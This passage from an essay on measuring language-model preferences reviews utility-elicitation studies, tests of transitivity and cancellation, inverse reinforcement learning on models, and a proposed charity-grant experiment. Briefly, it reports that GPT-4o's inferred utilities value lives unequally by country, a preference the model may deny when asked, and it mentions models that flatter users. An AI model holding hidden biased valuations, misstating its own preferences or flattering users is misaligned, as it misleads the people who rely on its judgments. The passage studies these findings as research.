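That estimate depends on choosing each lottery based on earlier answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected utility. Replacing some of their choices under uncertainty with choices between gambles at stated odds improved the precision of the utility estimates by less than 1 per cent. Helzner leaves the design of more informative gambles to future work.

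Even with well-chosen lotteries, the number of differences doubles with each new test. Twenty tests and three choices give about 2.1 million. The number is smaller if the agent's theory rules out most atoms. An observer can also reduce it to 42 by assuming that each test's result adds a fixed amount to the value of each choice, whatever the other results are. But this assumption doesn't follow from the theorem, and it is false for any agent that cares about combinations of results, such as a robot that minds the dark only when the floor is wet.

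### Asking language models what they prefer

A language model can easily answer questions about plans it will never carry out, which a warehouse robot can't do. In the largest early study of such answers, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

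They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The farther apart the averages are, relative to the noise, the more consistently the model should choose the better outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm picked the questions, favouring pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

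To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The outcomes have no conditions attached, so the test covers only the simplest case of cancellation.

They tested expected utility with two kinds of lottery. One kind had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For these, they compared the utility fitted to the model's choices about the lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became larger. This trend doesn't establish that the models satisfy expected utility, and part of it may reflect better arithmetic, since a model can work out that the example lottery pays $50 on average.

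In the other kind, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by how likely each is. This is Jeffrey's formula for the utility of a proposition. The gap again tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.68). However, if the utility of the general statement lies between those of the best and worst candidates, some set of probabilities will make the formula hold exactly. A strict test would therefore need separate evidence of what the model believes.

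Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

### How stable the measured utilities are

Some models always picked "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as an expression of indifference, because averaging over both orders turns it into an even split and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. But an agent that cannot compare two options might answer the same way. A small improvement to one option, such as an extra $10, could help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

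*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models choices between investment portfolios and found that the models largely satisfied the axioms it tested. When the two portfolios were identical, models favoured one position, but this did not change the result. Models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding another option not change how an agent chooses between the original ones.

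The utilities also remained stable when Mazeika and colleagues changed the language of the question, its punctuation, the labels of the options, or the amount of unrelated code around it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. The unrelated code gave the models no new role and no reason to answer differently, so stability when it is added doesn't guarantee stability in deployment.

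A more basic objection is that there may not be a single ranking to measure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair of 50 items. Two tasks, comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers. In the other two, the models chose the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should kill.

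Their test checks a property of choices that come from a single ranking with random noise. An agent that chooses this way and usually picks i over j and j over k should pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

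Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives each outcome its own variance, so it can produce some of these deviations. But it cannot produce a cycle like the one above, because the majority choice in each pair depends only on which outcome has the higher average.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings and draws one each time it answers. Each ranking may be transitive even if the combined answers form a cycle, as can happen when people vote. For the question of whom to sacrifice, they estimated that the number of rankings needed to explain the answers ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for the human data. Across all the tasks, a single ranking was enough in roughly a third of cases.

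If this is right, an observer could use the part of Blume and colleagues' theorem that covers incomplete preferences, recording a preference only where the model's rankings agree and leaving the other comparisons open. The set of utilities in the representation would then correspond to the model's different rankings. Fitting a single utility would instead average those rankings into one that the model may never use.

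### Stated choices and conduct

A utility that predicts a model's answers may not predict what the model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they were still only stating a choice rather than acting on one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They repeated the measurement with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The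 model had ranked the promised outcome highly in one version of each request and low in another. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promises.

| Difference between the two requests | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to try hard, or doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
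| Harmful outcome, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although they could clearly do better or worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it in other settings.

An agent that maximizes expected utility could behave the same way if it didn't believe in the sponsor, or thought that extra effort wouldn't affect who won. The last row counts against the idea that the models ignored the promises. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training could lower the quality of the work whatever the model believes about sponsors. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter could ask the models how likely they think payment is, or make the outcome depend visibly on the work.

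Stated probabilities would also help with the theorem's central ambiguity, because they offer a way to split each number into a belief and a value. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses them this way to infer a model's utilities from its decisions. The method works only if the stated probabilities are the ones that guide the model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis. If a stated probability captures everything the model believes about a case, other details of the case shouldn't help predict its decision once we know that probability. They often did, though only slightly for the strongest models.

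Someone might instead ask a model about a person's preferences and build a utility function from the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The answers departed too far from this pattern for one utility function to reproduce them.

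### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Other researchers infer a model's reward from what it writes, without asking it to compare anything. They further train a baseline model to produce answers that a scoring network rates highly, then try to recover the scores from the trained model's output. They can check their results because they choose the reward themselves.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They paired non-toxic answers from each trained model with toxic answers from its baseline, then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's answer higher by a clear margin. The rewards they recovered classified texts as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge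 that different rewards can explain the same output.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with this by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They describe each answer by a list of features φ, taken from the language model's internal representation, and assume its reward is a weighted sum θ·φ. The probability that the trained model prefers its own answer o⁺ to the baseline's answer o⁻ is then σ(α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]), where σ is the logistic function and α is a constant. They started with a broad prior over θ and updated it on five batches of answers in turn, and the distribution narrowed with each batch.

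They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. A model trained on the reward from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The early reward had separated toxic from non-toxic answers too, so an observer also needs to see how a system behaves when it maximizes the reward.

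Because the features come from the network, the observer doesn't have to list the states. But the distribution covers only weighted sums of those features, so it can become very narrow around the best sum even if the model's real objective is not a weighted sum.

The pairs also raise the menu problem again, because the trained model never saw the baseline's answer. Bou and colleagues have to assume that the model would have rejected it. They treat each prompt as a single decision, so there are no later states that could obscure part of the reward.

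Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for the effect of training. If training raises reward but penalizes departures from the baseline, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(baseline probability) × exp(R/β),

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. R is therefore β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. They trained a network to pick the trained model's answer out of a set that otherwise came from the baseline, and used its scores as the reward. The result had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. When they trained new models on it, judges preferred the new models' answers to the original's almost exactly half the time.

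Anything the two models have in common cancels in the ratio, so this reward leaves it out. If the baseline already flattered its users and training didn't change that, R will contain no sign of it. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour. Such a reward is enough to show what a round of training did, but not everything the model prefers.

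All three studies test whether the method recovers the reward the experimenters used. An agent might not adopt its training reward as its goal, as the fruit-picking machine showed, so a method could pass this test and still be wrong about a model's goals.

### A test of cancellation

None of these studies compares conditional plans as the theorem requires, and there seems to be no published test of cancellation on a language model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the four standard axioms for lotteries between outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns representation theorems into tests that need no answer key. It measures how incoherent a model's probabilities are by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them.

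Testing cancellation would take little compute. Suppose a charity must plan a grant for a region before it knows next year's conditions. The primitive tests are "there will be a drought" and "there will be a measles outbreak", and the primitive choices are to fund wells, clinics or schools. The two tests give four atoms, and with three choices for each atom there are 81 programs and 3,240 pairs of programs. Asking about every pair ten times in each order would take 64,800 short answers.

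The experimenter should write every plan as a table with four rows, one for each atom, so that no plan looks more complicated than another. The instructions should also state that checking the conditions uses no resources and that a computer drew both plans at random. Without the statement about random drawing, a model could treat the mention of drought in a plan as evidence that a drought is likely.

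Three questions are enough to reveal a violation. Here, "wells/clinics" means the plan that funds wells if there is a drought and clinics if there isn't.

| Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|
| wells/clinics | clinics/wells |
| clinics/schools | schools/clinics |
| schools/wells | wells/schools |

The plans in each column fund wells, clinics and schools once with a drought and once without, so the two lists match. A model that prefers Plan 1 in all three rows, or Plan 2 in all three, violates cancellation in the same way as the robot with nine programs. A test of transitivity would miss this violation, because no plan appears in more than one row.

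A model that answered at random would fail one time in four. A competent model would probably pass this example, since wells obviously matter more in a drought. A harder version would use choices not clearly connected to the weather, such as a library, a bridge and a radio station. With 50 choices there are 1,225 such swaps and 19,600 sets of three. The experimenter could compare the failure rate with the rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found for plain outcomes.

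For the full set of 81 programs, a computer can search for numbers u(atom, choice) that fit all the model's clear preferences. If no such numbers exist, the same calculation produces two matching lists that prove it, using at most nine different comparisons. The experimenter might count a preference as clear if the model picks the same plan in at least 18 of 20 answers. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would reach that level by chance in about one of the 3,240 pairs, so the experimenter would repeat the questions involved in any violation and count a failure only if the violation persists.

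A failure could have several causes, which separate checks can distinguish:

- **Equivalence.** The model compares two wordings of one plan, such as "if there is a drought then wells else clinics" and "if there is no drought then clinics else wells". It should have no clear preference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes a similar check on the probabilities that models give to future events.
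- **Transitivity.** The experimenter looks for cycles among the 81 programs.
- **Independence.** The model's preference between two plans that differ only in a drought should stay the same when the part they share changes.
- **Several rankings.** The experimenter puts all the questions in one conversation as well as in separate ones. If the violations disappear within a conversation, the model may be drawing a new ranking each time it starts.

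Violations that remain after these checks would be failures of cancellation itself.

Lotteries allow a stricter test. Consider a coin toss between "wells/clinics" and "clinics/wells", and another between funding wells whatever happens and funding clinics whatever happens. With or without a drought, both tosses give wells and clinics an even chance, so cancellation requires the model to be indifferent between the two tosses. The experimenter can also check measurements against one another. Suppose the measurements imply that one improvement to a plan is worth half as much to the model as a second, and the second half as much as a third. The model should then be indifferent between the first for certain and a 25 per cent chance of the third. If it is indifferent at 40 per cent instead, no single utility fits its answers.

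A model that reasons before answering might satisfy cancellation by writing down a score for each choice in each atom and adding them up, but it might invent different scores in the next conversation. The experimenter should therefore measure the numbers again in other deployment contexts. The model may not act on the choices it makes on paper, so it should also run the charity in a simulation, where it commits to one of two plans, learns whether there is a drought, and then spends the money itself. If it abandons the plan it chose, the numbers describe only its answers.
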